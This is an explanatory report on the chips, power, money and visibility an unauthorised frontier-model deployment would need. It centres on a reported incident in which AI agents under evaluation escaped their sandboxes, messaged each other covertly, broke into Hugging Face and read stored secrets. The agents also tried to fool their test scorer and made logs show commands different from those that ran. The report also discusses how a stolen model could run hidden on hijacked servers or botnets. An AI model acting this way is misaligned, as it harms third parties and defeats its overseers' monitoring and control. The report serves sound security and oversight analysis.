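# The resource footprint of an unauthorised frontier model deployment and how visible it is

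## What is an unauthorised model deployment, and has one happened?

An unauthorised model deployment is an AI model running somewhere its developer has not permitted. People may have stolen the model, or it may have copied itself out of its developer's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The concern is mainly about frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep these on machines they own or rent, where staff can monitor a model, restrict it and switch it off. They can't do this to a copy running elsewhere. But the copy still needs specialised chips, electricity, a network connection and money, and most of these come from suppliers who keep records and might notice unusual activity.

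### The parts of a running model

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Producing the weights takes months of training on large clusters of machines. Running the model afterwards, which engineers call inference, takes far less. It requires the file, widely available software and enough suitable chips. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the training data or cluster, which is why discussions of theft centre on that file.

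Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To write each token, a model's chips fetch its weights from memory (all of them, or only some in many recent models) and do arithmetic with them, so a long answer repeats this work thousands of times. Ordinary processors are too slow to do this for a large model, so operators use accelerators, which are chips built for AI work. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. A frontier model is usually too big for one accelerator's memory, so its operator spreads the weights over several closely connected ones. An instance is one complete copy of the model, loaded and ready to run.

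An instance normally serves many streams of work at once. News reports tend to count agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a thousand agents may share far fewer instances. Analysts compare different hardware by converting it into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator from 2022 that performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory, so a group of small chips can equal an H100 by this measure and still be poorly suited to running a large model.

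### Three cases that leave different traces

In the simplest case, a very large file containing the model's weights leaves the developer's network, and accelerators at another site later start drawing power to run the model. The developer has one good chance to notice, while the file is being transferred, and after that detection depends on outsiders.

Someone can also steal a customer's password or key and use the model through it, without moving the weights. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. It fits the definition only loosely, since the model runs where its developer wants it to, but for a user the developer never approved. The stolen access leaves traces in usage logs and the victim's bill, and the provider can stop it by cancelling the key. An agent might also persist this way. The program that keeps an agent going, its harness, is small and separate from the weights, so a harness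 on an outside machine with working credentials could keep calling a model whose weights had not moved.

A model can also use its developer's own machines without permission. No files leave the developer, no new customer appears, and power use shows little or nothing unusual because the accelerators were already running. Only the developer's records of who started which job can reveal the activity, and a model with administrator rights may be able to alter them.

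For stolen weights there are four broad places to run.

| Place | What the operator needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud accelerators | An account and a means of payment | The cloud provider; payment companies |
| Hijacked servers | Access to an organisation's accelerators | The owner, through bills, slow jobs and hardware readings; its security staff |
| Scattered infected devices (a botnet) | Control of many consumer machines over the internet | Device owners; internet providers; researchers who track botnets |
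| Purchased hardware | Capital, premises and a power connection | Chip sellers; banks; grid operators; satellite analysts if the site is large |

The cloud provider has the closest view of these observers, because it owns the machines and knows, at least nominally, who the customer is. If the operator buys its own hardware, no outside party can inspect it in the same way. A government or large company that already owns accelerators would not need to buy any, and could hide a stolen model among its ordinary work.

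### What has happened so far

Model weights have spread further than a developer intended. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked beyond the researchers Meta had shared them with. Two US senators complained of "seemingly minimal" protections, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, a release from Senator Hawley's office. But Meta had already given the weights to outsiders, and the question is harder for closed models, whose developers share the weights with nobody.

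In April 2026, senators asked nine AI companies how they vet staff and how many employees with privileged access to model weights are Chinese nationals, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The questions show that the senators worry about weights being stolen, but they are not evidence that any have been. The best-documented loss of control over a closed frontier model is the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The published accounts of it neither confirm nor rule out that a copy of the weights ran outside OpenAI's control.

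The lack of public reports of other cases is only weak evidence that there were none. A theft may go unnoticed, and a company that notices one may have no duty to disclose it. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that new laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

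### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of comparable scale that the company never meant to release. The research model was responsible for most of what followed. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Many found a way to exchange messages through an internal service for downloading software, and later to reach the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

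*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the evaluation group METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

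#### Whose computers

The models' inference ran on different machines from the commands they issued. OpenAI had launched the evaluation runs and supplied the computing power for them, and in its first statement OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models used "a substantial amount of inference compute" to get out. The agents' commands ran first in OpenAI's sandboxes and later on other people's machines. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI lists 41 Hugging Face servers, a container that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and a user's account at an unnamed storage service, where the agents staged files.

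On 19 July the agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster in OpenAI's cloud, where they read 956 stored secrets and created network gateways. Responders later shut down six small workloads that the models had created and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI does not describe a copy of a model running in any of these places, inside or outside the company, so by the strict definition this was not a case of weights running elsewhere. The agents went far beyond their permission, which makes the incident closest to unauthorised use of the developer's own machines. It fits that description only in part, because OpenAI had started the runs itself.

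#### Who noticed, and when

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had several early warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a network scan inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down the software-download service. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and rebuilt it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

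The victim, Hugging Face, noticed next. The agents first ran commands on its servers on the afternoon of 11 July, and METR notes that Hugging Face reports cutting off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It did not yet know whose agents they were, and neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

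OpenAI's own discovery began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual use of internal identities. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

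Security staff call the time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery the dwell time, and here it depends on the starting point:

- about two days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to Hugging Face cutting off access
- just under eight days from those commands to OpenAI's alert of 19 July
- eleven and a half days from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to that alert
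- 54 days from the first unintended internet access on 26 May to that alert, although some staff had seen part of the activity at the time

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also puts OpenAI's discovery about a week after the breach. Whichever figure is right, OpenAI, which was running the models, learned of the break-in after Hugging Face did.

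Shutting everything down took longer still. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down by 23 July, and that it stopped all training and inference of the model itself on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, that was still handling a little traffic. Ten days therefore passed between the alert and the shutdown of the last known version, even though OpenAI controlled the machines and could search them at will. This delay is a reason to doubt that a developer would quickly spot a model misusing the developer's own hardware.

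None of the alerts in OpenAI's timeline came from power draw, accelerator use or cost. The closest thing to a resource signal was the outage of 4 July, when a download service failed. This is not very surprising, because resource metering does not distinguish unauthorised work from the authorised job it runs inside. OpenAI had also deliberately allowed some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products offer, so its staff expected heavy inference.

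Reading the models' reasoning would probably have worked better. These models write out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors of those steps would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors were not running on these evaluations; an employee told Booth that models under evaluation sit on a separate system that is not monitored by default. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors' detection of this type of behaviour after learning what to look for. Such monitoring also works only where the developer runs the model, so it would not detect a copy running on somebody else's hardware.

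Outsiders later found activity that OpenAI had not described. In a letter of 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, left over several weeks by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June and took steps to cut off access. Models from other developers have also escaped. An internal deployment of Anthropic's Mythos model gained unauthorised access, which Anthropic discovered when the model emailed a researcher.

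### Did a copy of the weights leave?

After the incident, OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the checkpoints' encryption keys. It also promised tighter control over access to weights in general. A careful company would do all this whether or not it suspected a theft. Neither the technical report nor the accompanying summary states whether any weights left OpenAI's systems.

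METR's investigation cannot supply the missing information. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude the extent of the security compromise, and the period under review ended on 13 July, six days before the agents took over the research cluster.

Some commentators argued that OpenAI had not noticed for days that its agents were loose, so it should prove to independent experts that no copy was running on someone else's computer. They wanted every developer to do the same after every escape. Members of Congress came close to making the same request. In August Casar (2026) and more than two dozen colleagues asked whether OpenAI had known that the model could move to other servers. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had still not explained where the stolen data and credentials went, or on what basis it could claim to have found every unauthorised action.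 Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 further questions, with answers due by 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Others thought the demand was misplaced because of how developers arrange their machines. An agent usually depends on three separate systems. An inference server holds the weights and produces tokens, a second server runs the harness, which passes text back and forth, and a third, the sandbox, executes the agent's commands. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox reaches the test machines, which don't hold the weights. Developers also guard inference servers much more heavily, partly by limiting how much data can leave them. If that separation held, the attack on Hugging Face barely changes the probability that weights escaped.

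The separation argument seems to me more likely to be right, and OpenAI's report gives it some support. The cluster that the agents took over supported virtual machines for sandboxes, and the report does not mention an inference server among the compromised systems. But the people making the argument were mostly inferring OpenAI's layout from common practice. The agents did move beyond the test machines on 19 July, and the secrets they read included credentials for cloud identity services and for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Whether the argument holds depends mainly on what those credentials gave access to, and OpenAI has not published enough to settle that.

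The agents' own transcripts would not settle the question either. METR found that in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had made the record show one command while a different one ran, although the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Records that the agents could not change, such as access logs for the stored weights and measurements of the data leaving the inference servers, would be better evidence if someone other than OpenAI checked them.

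## What is the least hardware that can run a frontier model?

The minimum hardware needed to run a model depends mainly on memory. A machine with too little processing power will still finish its work eventually, but a model that doesn't fit in the accelerators' memory either fails to start or runs very slowly.

### Memory for the weights

The weights take up most of the space, and a short formula gives their size:

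memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are a model's individual weights. Developers have usually stored each one in 16 bits, but many now release files that use eight or four, a reduction called quantisation. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, 1 TB at eight and 0.5 TB at four.

The best worked example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It was then the largest open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which nearly every layer contains 896 small networks called experts. Each token passes through only 16 of them, plus two that every token uses.

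This design reduces the arithmetic needed but not the memory. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded, as the chipmaker AMD (2026) explains in its guide to running K3.

The released files take up 1.56 TB, more than the 1.4 TB that 2.8 trillion parameters would need at four bits each. AMD's breakdown of the files explains the difference. The experts hold about 2.72 trillion of the parameters, in a four-bit format that also stores a shared scaling factor for each small block of numbers. This brings their size to about 4.25 bits per parameter, or 1.45 TB. The other 57 billion or so parameters, most of which are used for every token, stay at 16 bits and add 0.11 TB.

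Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X accelerators have 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory each. A machine usually has eight, for a total of 2.3 TB, so K3 fits. Eight of Nvidia's B200s, with 192 GB each, have 1.54 TB, slightly less than the files need. The shortfall is larger in practice because the software copies some parts of the model onto every chip. AMD calculates that each of eight chips has to hold 205 GB.

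### Memory for conversations

A running model also needs working memory for each conversation. It stores intermediate results from the text so far in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. In most designs this cache grows with each token.

Moonshot designed K3 to keep the cache small. Only 24 of its 93 layers have a cache that grows with the conversation, and that cache is compressed. The other 69 store a fixed-size summary. AMD estimates that one million-token conversation adds only 15 GB per chip if the cache uses eight-bit numbers. About 29% of each chip's memory would then be free, before software overheads.

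A different design could need far more memory. SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, calculates that the same conversation would take about 105 GB on one chip if all 93 layers kept a compressed 16-bit cache. Without the compression, SGLang's figures imply a cache of more than 4 TB across the machine, almost three times the size of K3. Nobody outside the companies knows how closed models cache conversations, so even a reliable parameter count would leave their memory needs uncertain.

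### Loading a model and serving it well

Eight accelerators are enough to run K3. AMD loaded it on eight MI355Xs and checked its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems, with conversations limited to about 16,000 tokens. AMD made no claims about speed. NVIDIA (2026) also lists eight GB300 chips as its test hardware.

Serving many users takes more memory. vLLM is another widely used program for running models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that K3 "can barely fit" in a machine with eight B300s. AMD's estimate of the free memory sounds more generous because it counts one conversation, whereas a commercial service handles many.

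*Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested how many coding sessions a B300 machine running K3 could usefully serve at once. The testers replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the median turn had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. After loading the weights, the machine had room to cache 3.25 million tokens. Its total output rose as the testers added sessions, up to eight at once, and then stopped rising. With more than eight, the machine kept discarding cached results that it would soon need again, and could reuse less than 10% of its cached results, against 95% in theory.

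One machine can therefore run about eight coding agents with long histories at full efficiency. The same cache would hold roughly 200 conversations of 16,000 tokens each. If the software doesn't store the same cache on every chip, adding a second eight-chip machine can more than quadruple the memory left for conversations, because the weights already fill most of the first machine's memory.

Speed for a single user is less of a problem. On 16 GB300s, vLLM produced 118 tokens a second for one user. This rose to 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that runs K3 for customers, reports only 50 to 64 tokens a second per user in an early configuration. That configuration could handle only two sessions per hardware pair, and Umans called it "a lab result, not a product".

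Moonshot (Kimi, 2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators joined by fast links. With more chips, each one holds fewer experts and has room for more conversations. When a chip reads an expert from memory, it can apply that expert to tokens from many users at once, which lowers the cost per token.

The chips have to exchange results in almost every layer, so slow links leave them waiting much of the time. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026) reports simulations of K3 in 192 arrangements of chips and networks. Communication took 89% of the time on average, and the slowest arrangement took almost 16 times as long as the fastest. These simulated results help explain why Moonshot asks for a tightly connected cluster, and why splitting a model over the internet would be much harder.

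Older chips also work, but more of them are needed. The recipe in vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) uses two machines with H200s, an earlier Nvidia chip with 141 GB of memory. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* gives a larger configuration of 32 H200s for one copy of the model.

| Accelerators | Total memory | Suitability for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × B200 | 1.5 TB | Too small for the weights |
| 8 × B300 or MI355X | 2.3 TB | One copy fits; about eight long coding sessions at once on B300s |
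| 16 × H200 | 2.3 TB | vLLM's recipe for this chip |
| 16 × B200 | 3.1 TB | vLLM's minimum for this chip |
| 32 × H200 | 4.5 TB | NVIDIA's recipe for this chip |
| 64 or more | 18 TB with 288 GB chips | Moonshot's recommendation |

The recommendation of 64 is for efficiency, so someone who wanted only a few agents and didn't mind paying more per token could ignore it.

If speed doesn't matter, the minimum is lower still, because a server's ordinary memory can also hold the weights. It is cheaper than an accelerator's memory but much slower. K3 has to read roughly 140 GB of weights for each token when it serves one user. Eight modern accelerators can do this a few hundred times a second at best, whereas ordinary memory that delivers 300 GB a second can do it about twice a second. At that speed, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens for a task would take around 14 hours. That might suit a patient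 operator with one task, but it would be too slow for running many agents or reacting quickly to defenders.

### How large are the closed models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their frontier models, so outsiders have to infer them. One method uses speed and price, since a larger model is slower and more expensive to run. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which produced 100 to 150 tokens a second at a third of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4, but warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The method depends on guesses about a company's profit margin, its chips and how many users share them.

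Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to avoid those guesses by testing how many obscure facts a model has stored. A model can't use reasoning to work out the year a small museum opened, as it can with a logic puzzle, so it has to have stored the fact. Earlier research suggests that models store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that has stored more rare facts should be larger.

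The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Li gave it to 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line relating each model's score to the logarithm of its size. This line gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. For mixture-of-experts models, scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the active number. This makes the method useful here, because the total determines how much memory a model needs.

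The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters and that GPT-4o has 720 billion, more than three times Erdil's figure for GPT-4o.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two serious problems. The original scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, so small models, which guess a lot, should often have had negative scores on the hard questions. Contrary to the paper's description, Li's code raised those scores to zero. This made the fitted line too flat, so a modestly higher score produced a vastly larger size estimate. Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

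Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't believe that number either, because they take the size of the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to give reliable figures for individual models. They still think the basic idea is sound.

Li has since revised the paper, dropping the penalty for wrong answers and removing 89 questions. Li now estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has about 3.5 trillion. The revision is an improvement, but two weaknesses remain. On the new line, a score five percentage points higher doubles the estimated size, and above a trillion parameters the line is fitted to only two models of known size. A model that often declines to answer also looks smaller than it is. The estimate for Claude Opus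 drops from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. K3 would be a useful check because its size is public and it is larger than any model Li used to fit the line.

The uncertainty affects the hardware requirement less than one might expect. The table shows how many 288 GB accelerators the weights alone would fill at several model sizes.

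| Assumed parameters | Basis | Four bits each | Eight bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | Benjamin and Lawrence's correction; low end of Li's range | 0.75 TB, 3 chips | 1.5 TB, 6 chips |
| 4.7 trillion | Li's revised estimate | 2.35 TB, 9 chips | 4.7 TB, 17 chips |
| 10 trillion | Li's first estimate, rounded up | 5 TB, 18 chips | 10 TB, 35 chips |
| 15.1 trillion | High end of Li's range | 7.55 TB, 27 chips | 15.1 TB, 53 chips |

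A working copy needs more than this. If a 10-trillion-parameter model had the same overhead as K3's files, its weights would take about 5.6 TB and fill 20 chips. In practice, its operator would probably use at least three eight-chip machines. Nvidia also sells racks of 72 connected GB300s. Each rack has more than 20 TB of memory, enough for every case in the table. So the minimum for a closed frontier model is probably between one machine and one rack, and the building would not need to look like a data centre.

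### Quantisation

A thief may have to quantise the stolen weights to reach the four-bit figures above. If the developer stores them at 16 bits, a 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 20 TB. But developers have good reasons to quantise the models they serve, so a smaller version may already exist on their machines.

The loss of quality depends on when the rounding happens. Moonshot used quantisation-aware training, simulating four-bit weights during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to them. The scores on K3's model card are therefore for a four-bit model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, K3 scored 93.5, compared with 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4, compared with 28.6 and 32.3 for the other two, respectively.

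These results show that a four-bit model can come close to the frontier, but not how much performance K3 lost to quantisation, because Moonshot has not released a 16-bit version for comparison. Rounding a finished model's weights to eight bits usually reduces its performance only slightly, while rounding to four or fewer reduces it more. A model trained without preparation for quantisation would probably lose more than K3.

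Using fewer bits also reduces the data read for each token, which should make a model faster, but only if the chip handles the number format well. SemiAnalysis compared two four-bit formats on the same B200 chips, using Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, two of K3's predecessors. The format that the chips support directly was 2.45 to 2.74 times cheaper per token. Someone running a quantised model on whatever hardware was available might save memory but gain little speed.

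There is little room to shrink K3 further by quantising it. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, answers "mostly no" to the question of whether users can do so, and suggests about 2 TB of memory as a starting point for real traffic.

### Smaller and distilled models

A smaller model lowers the minimum much further than quantisation does. Developers often make one by distillation, which means training it to match a larger model, for example on text the larger model has written. The distilled model has different weights, so someone who stole a frontier model and wanted a distilled version would have to run the original for a while and then pay for the training. Distillation therefore helps more after the first deployment than before it.

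*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year, based on results for more than 5,000 open models. That figure is for an average score of 35%, on a leaderboard where the best model reached 52%, so it describes models well below the frontier. Puri also acknowledges that developers may tune their models to do well on such tests.

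In Li's data, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about two percentage points a month among open-weight models of the same size, while knowledge of obscure facts hardly changed between late 2023 and mid-2026. Benjamin and Lawrence tested the finding about facts in several ways and could not overturn it. This suggests that a small model can become good at reasoning and using tools while still knowing fewer rare facts than a large one. That gap is a fairly mild handicap for an agent that can search the web.

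A recent example is the model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It beat GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family as Sol, on one test of using software tools, and beat both GPT-5.6 models in the comparison on a simulated banking task. Its main weakness was expert-level science, including the CritPt benchmark. At four bits, its weights would take about 190 GB and fit on a single 288 GB accelerator. One chip in November 2026 could therefore run a model that rivals closed models from earlier in the year on some kinds of agent work.

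### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can already run open-weight models, so the added danger of a stolen frontier model depends partly on how far ahead of them it is. The research group Epoch AI measures this gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

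The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The best open-weight model at that time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

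The cyber figure matters most here because breaking into other computers is one way an unauthorised deployment could get hardware. If the lag holds, open-weight models will match the hacking ability of July's best public closed models in early 2027. A stolen model's advantage over freely available ones would then last months rather than years, unless the thief could keep stealing newer versions.

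Open-weight models also make a stolen model harder to identify. Companies and researchers can rent eight B300s to run K3 openly, and a closed model of similar size would need about the same machine. An observer could not tell from the amount of hardware which of the two was running.

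## What would running it at a useful scale cost in chips, power and money?

Eight accelerators can run a copy of Kimi K3, but the copy's daily output and cost depend on how its operator uses the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish such figures for their own models, so this section uses K3 as a stand-in. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) do the same in *AgentX* because they think K3 has about as many parameters as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5. They don't explain how they reached this view, but Li's estimate of 3.5 trillion parameters for Fable 5 is not far from K3's count.

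### Reading, writing and sharing a machine

An output token takes up much more of a machine's time than an input token. The chips can process thousands of input tokens in parallel, in a stage called prefill, where the main limit is arithmetic speed. They produce output one token at a time, in a stage called decode. For each new token they fetch the active weights from memory again, so the main limit is memory speed.

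An agent sends its whole history back to the model with every request, including each file it has opened and each command it has run. If the server still has the results for the earlier part in its key-value cache, it only needs to process the new part. An agent's token count can therefore be enormous even though the chips do little work for most of those tokens.

Sharing a machine among users makes each token cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of GLM-5, an open-weight model that has to read about 21 gigabytes of weights for each output token at four bits. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second in total, so in theory a single user could get about 3,000 tokens a second. In practice the chips spend most of their time starting and synchronising thousands of small operations, and the fastest result for a single user was around 500 tokens a second. When users share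 the machine, one read of the weights can serve several users' tokens. With 30 users the saving is less than thirtyfold in a mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens need different experts.

When more users share the same chips, each user waits longer. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200, so replies that were ten times faster cost about 30 times as much per token. An agent working unattended can usually tolerate slow replies, so an unauthorised operator could choose the slower, cheaper settings unless the agent had to react quickly.

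A simple formula turns throughput into money:

cost per million tokens = price per chip-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

### What K3 costs to run

The best public measurements come from InferenceX, a set of benchmarks that SemiAnalysis runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips. Its test for agents replays the 393 Claude Code sessions that Chen and colleagues used, each with at least 20 requests. The requests have a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, or about 320 input tokens for each output token. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* illustrates a late request in such a session, with 234,900 input tokens from the cache, 1,600 new input tokens and 390 output tokens.

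K3 handled 6,083 tokens a second per chip on B300s, using four-bit weights and the vLLM software, while each user received 50 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*. At $2.26 per chip-hour and almost 22 million tokens per chip each hour, a million tokens cost about 10 cents. That cost rose with the speed each user received, from 8 cents at 30 tokens a second to 15 cents at 100 and 31 cents at 200.

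The $2.26 an hour is SemiAnalysis' July 2026 estimate of what a very large cloud company pays to own and run a B300. It covers the server, electricity, building space and the cost of capital. The equivalent for a GB300 is $2.31. A smaller buyer would pay more and would need most of the money in advance, though the hourly figure spreads the purchase over years.

The GB300 is nearly the same chip as the B300, but Nvidia sells it in racks of 72 with fast links between all of them. This matters a great deal for a model as large as K3. In November, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 performance per dollar* put the cost per million tokens, at a speed of 76 tokens a second per user, at 14 cents on B300s and 3.6 cents on GB300s. The extra memory for conversations lets a rack serve many more agents at once.

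The GB300 figure may be too favourable. Operators of these racks often assign some chips to reading and others to writing. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* warns that its costs for such setups count only the reading chips or only the writing chips, so they can't be compared directly with the costs of ordinary setups. If the K3 results have the same problem, the rack's real advantage is smaller than fourfold.

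#### Better software

Recent software also accounts for part of the difference. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* recorded 8,047 tokens a second per GB300 at 50 tokens a second per user, or 8 cents per million tokens. By September the cost at the same per-user speed had fallen to 3.8 cents, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*. Over about the same period, the cost on AMD's MI355X fell from 26 cents to 6.3 cents, while the cost on B300s barely changed.

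Costs have also fallen for smaller models. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* for November lists GLM-5.2 and 5.3 on B200s at 2.9 cents per million tokens, 53% less than at the start of October. The software is mostly open source, so whoever runs a stolen model may benefit from the improvements too, if the model's design is close enough to those of the open models that engineers have tuned the software for.

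A skilled team still gets much better results than a beginner. Umans ran K3 on a single machine with eight B300s and handled 16 simultaneous requests of 8,000 tokens each while keeping every user above 32 tokens a second. The cloud company Lambda published a basic recipe for 16 B200s that took about 103 milliseconds per output token with 32 simultaneous requests, or roughly ten tokens a second for each user. An agent could work at that speed, but tasks that need much writing would take several times as long.

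#### Older chips

Older chips do far worse. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* gives 70 tokens a second per H200 and 11,814 per GB300 when each user gets 107 tokens a second. A million tokens cost $4.85 on the H200s, even though an H200 costs only about half as much per hour as a GB300. At 70 tokens a second each, 1,000 H200s would handle 6 billion tokens a day, only about twice as many as eight B300s.

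Quilici and colleagues explain that K3 is very large for this generation of chips, and that neither Nvidia nor vLLM's maintainers had made it a priority to tune K3 for them, so tuning could close some of the gap. But the gap is a real obstacle for anyone who hijacks servers and has to use whatever chips the victim bought a few years ago.

### Four sizes of deployment

The table below uses the November results at 76 tokens a second per user, assuming the chips are busy all day. The smallest deployment is a single B300 machine, and the others use GB300 racks.

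| Accelerators | Facility power | Monthly cost, owned | Monthly cost, rented at $5 an hour | Tokens per day | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 kW | $13,000 | $29,000 | 3.1 billion | 7 |
| 72 | 153 kW | $121,000 | $263,000 | 111 billion | 170 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 MW | $1.7 million | $3.7 million | 1.5 trillion | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 21 MW | $17 million | $37 million | 15 trillion | 24,000 |

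The monthly cost of owning the chips is the number of chips times the hourly ownership cost times 730 hours. For eight B300s, that is 8 × $2.26 × 730, or about $13,200.

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives a maximum power of 1.4 kilowatts for the chip alone and 2.12 kilowatts including its share of the processors, network equipment and cooling. The table also uses 2.12 kilowatts for the B300. SemiAnalysis' test fleet of more than 1,000 chips of several kinds uses about 2 megawatts, which is consistent with that figure. A makeshift site with poor cooling would need more. Epoch AI finds that cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to the power of the computing equipment at large AI data centres. Average use is typically 60% to 80% of a site's capacity because some equipment is always idle or under maintenance.

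At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a GB300 costs about 21 cents an hour, less than a tenth of the chip's hourly ownership cost. An operator who got the chips for free would avoid nearly all of the expense.

The tokens-per-day figures come from dividing each chip's hourly cost by its cost per million tokens. A B300 that costs $2.26 an hour and produces a million tokens for 14 cents must handle about 16 million tokens an hour, and a GB300 at 3.6 cents about 64 million. If SemiAnalysis' accounting does overstate the GB300's output, the rack's 111 billion tokens a day is too high. A reasonable cautious figure is 50 billion, based on the August measurement of 8,047 tokens a second per chip.

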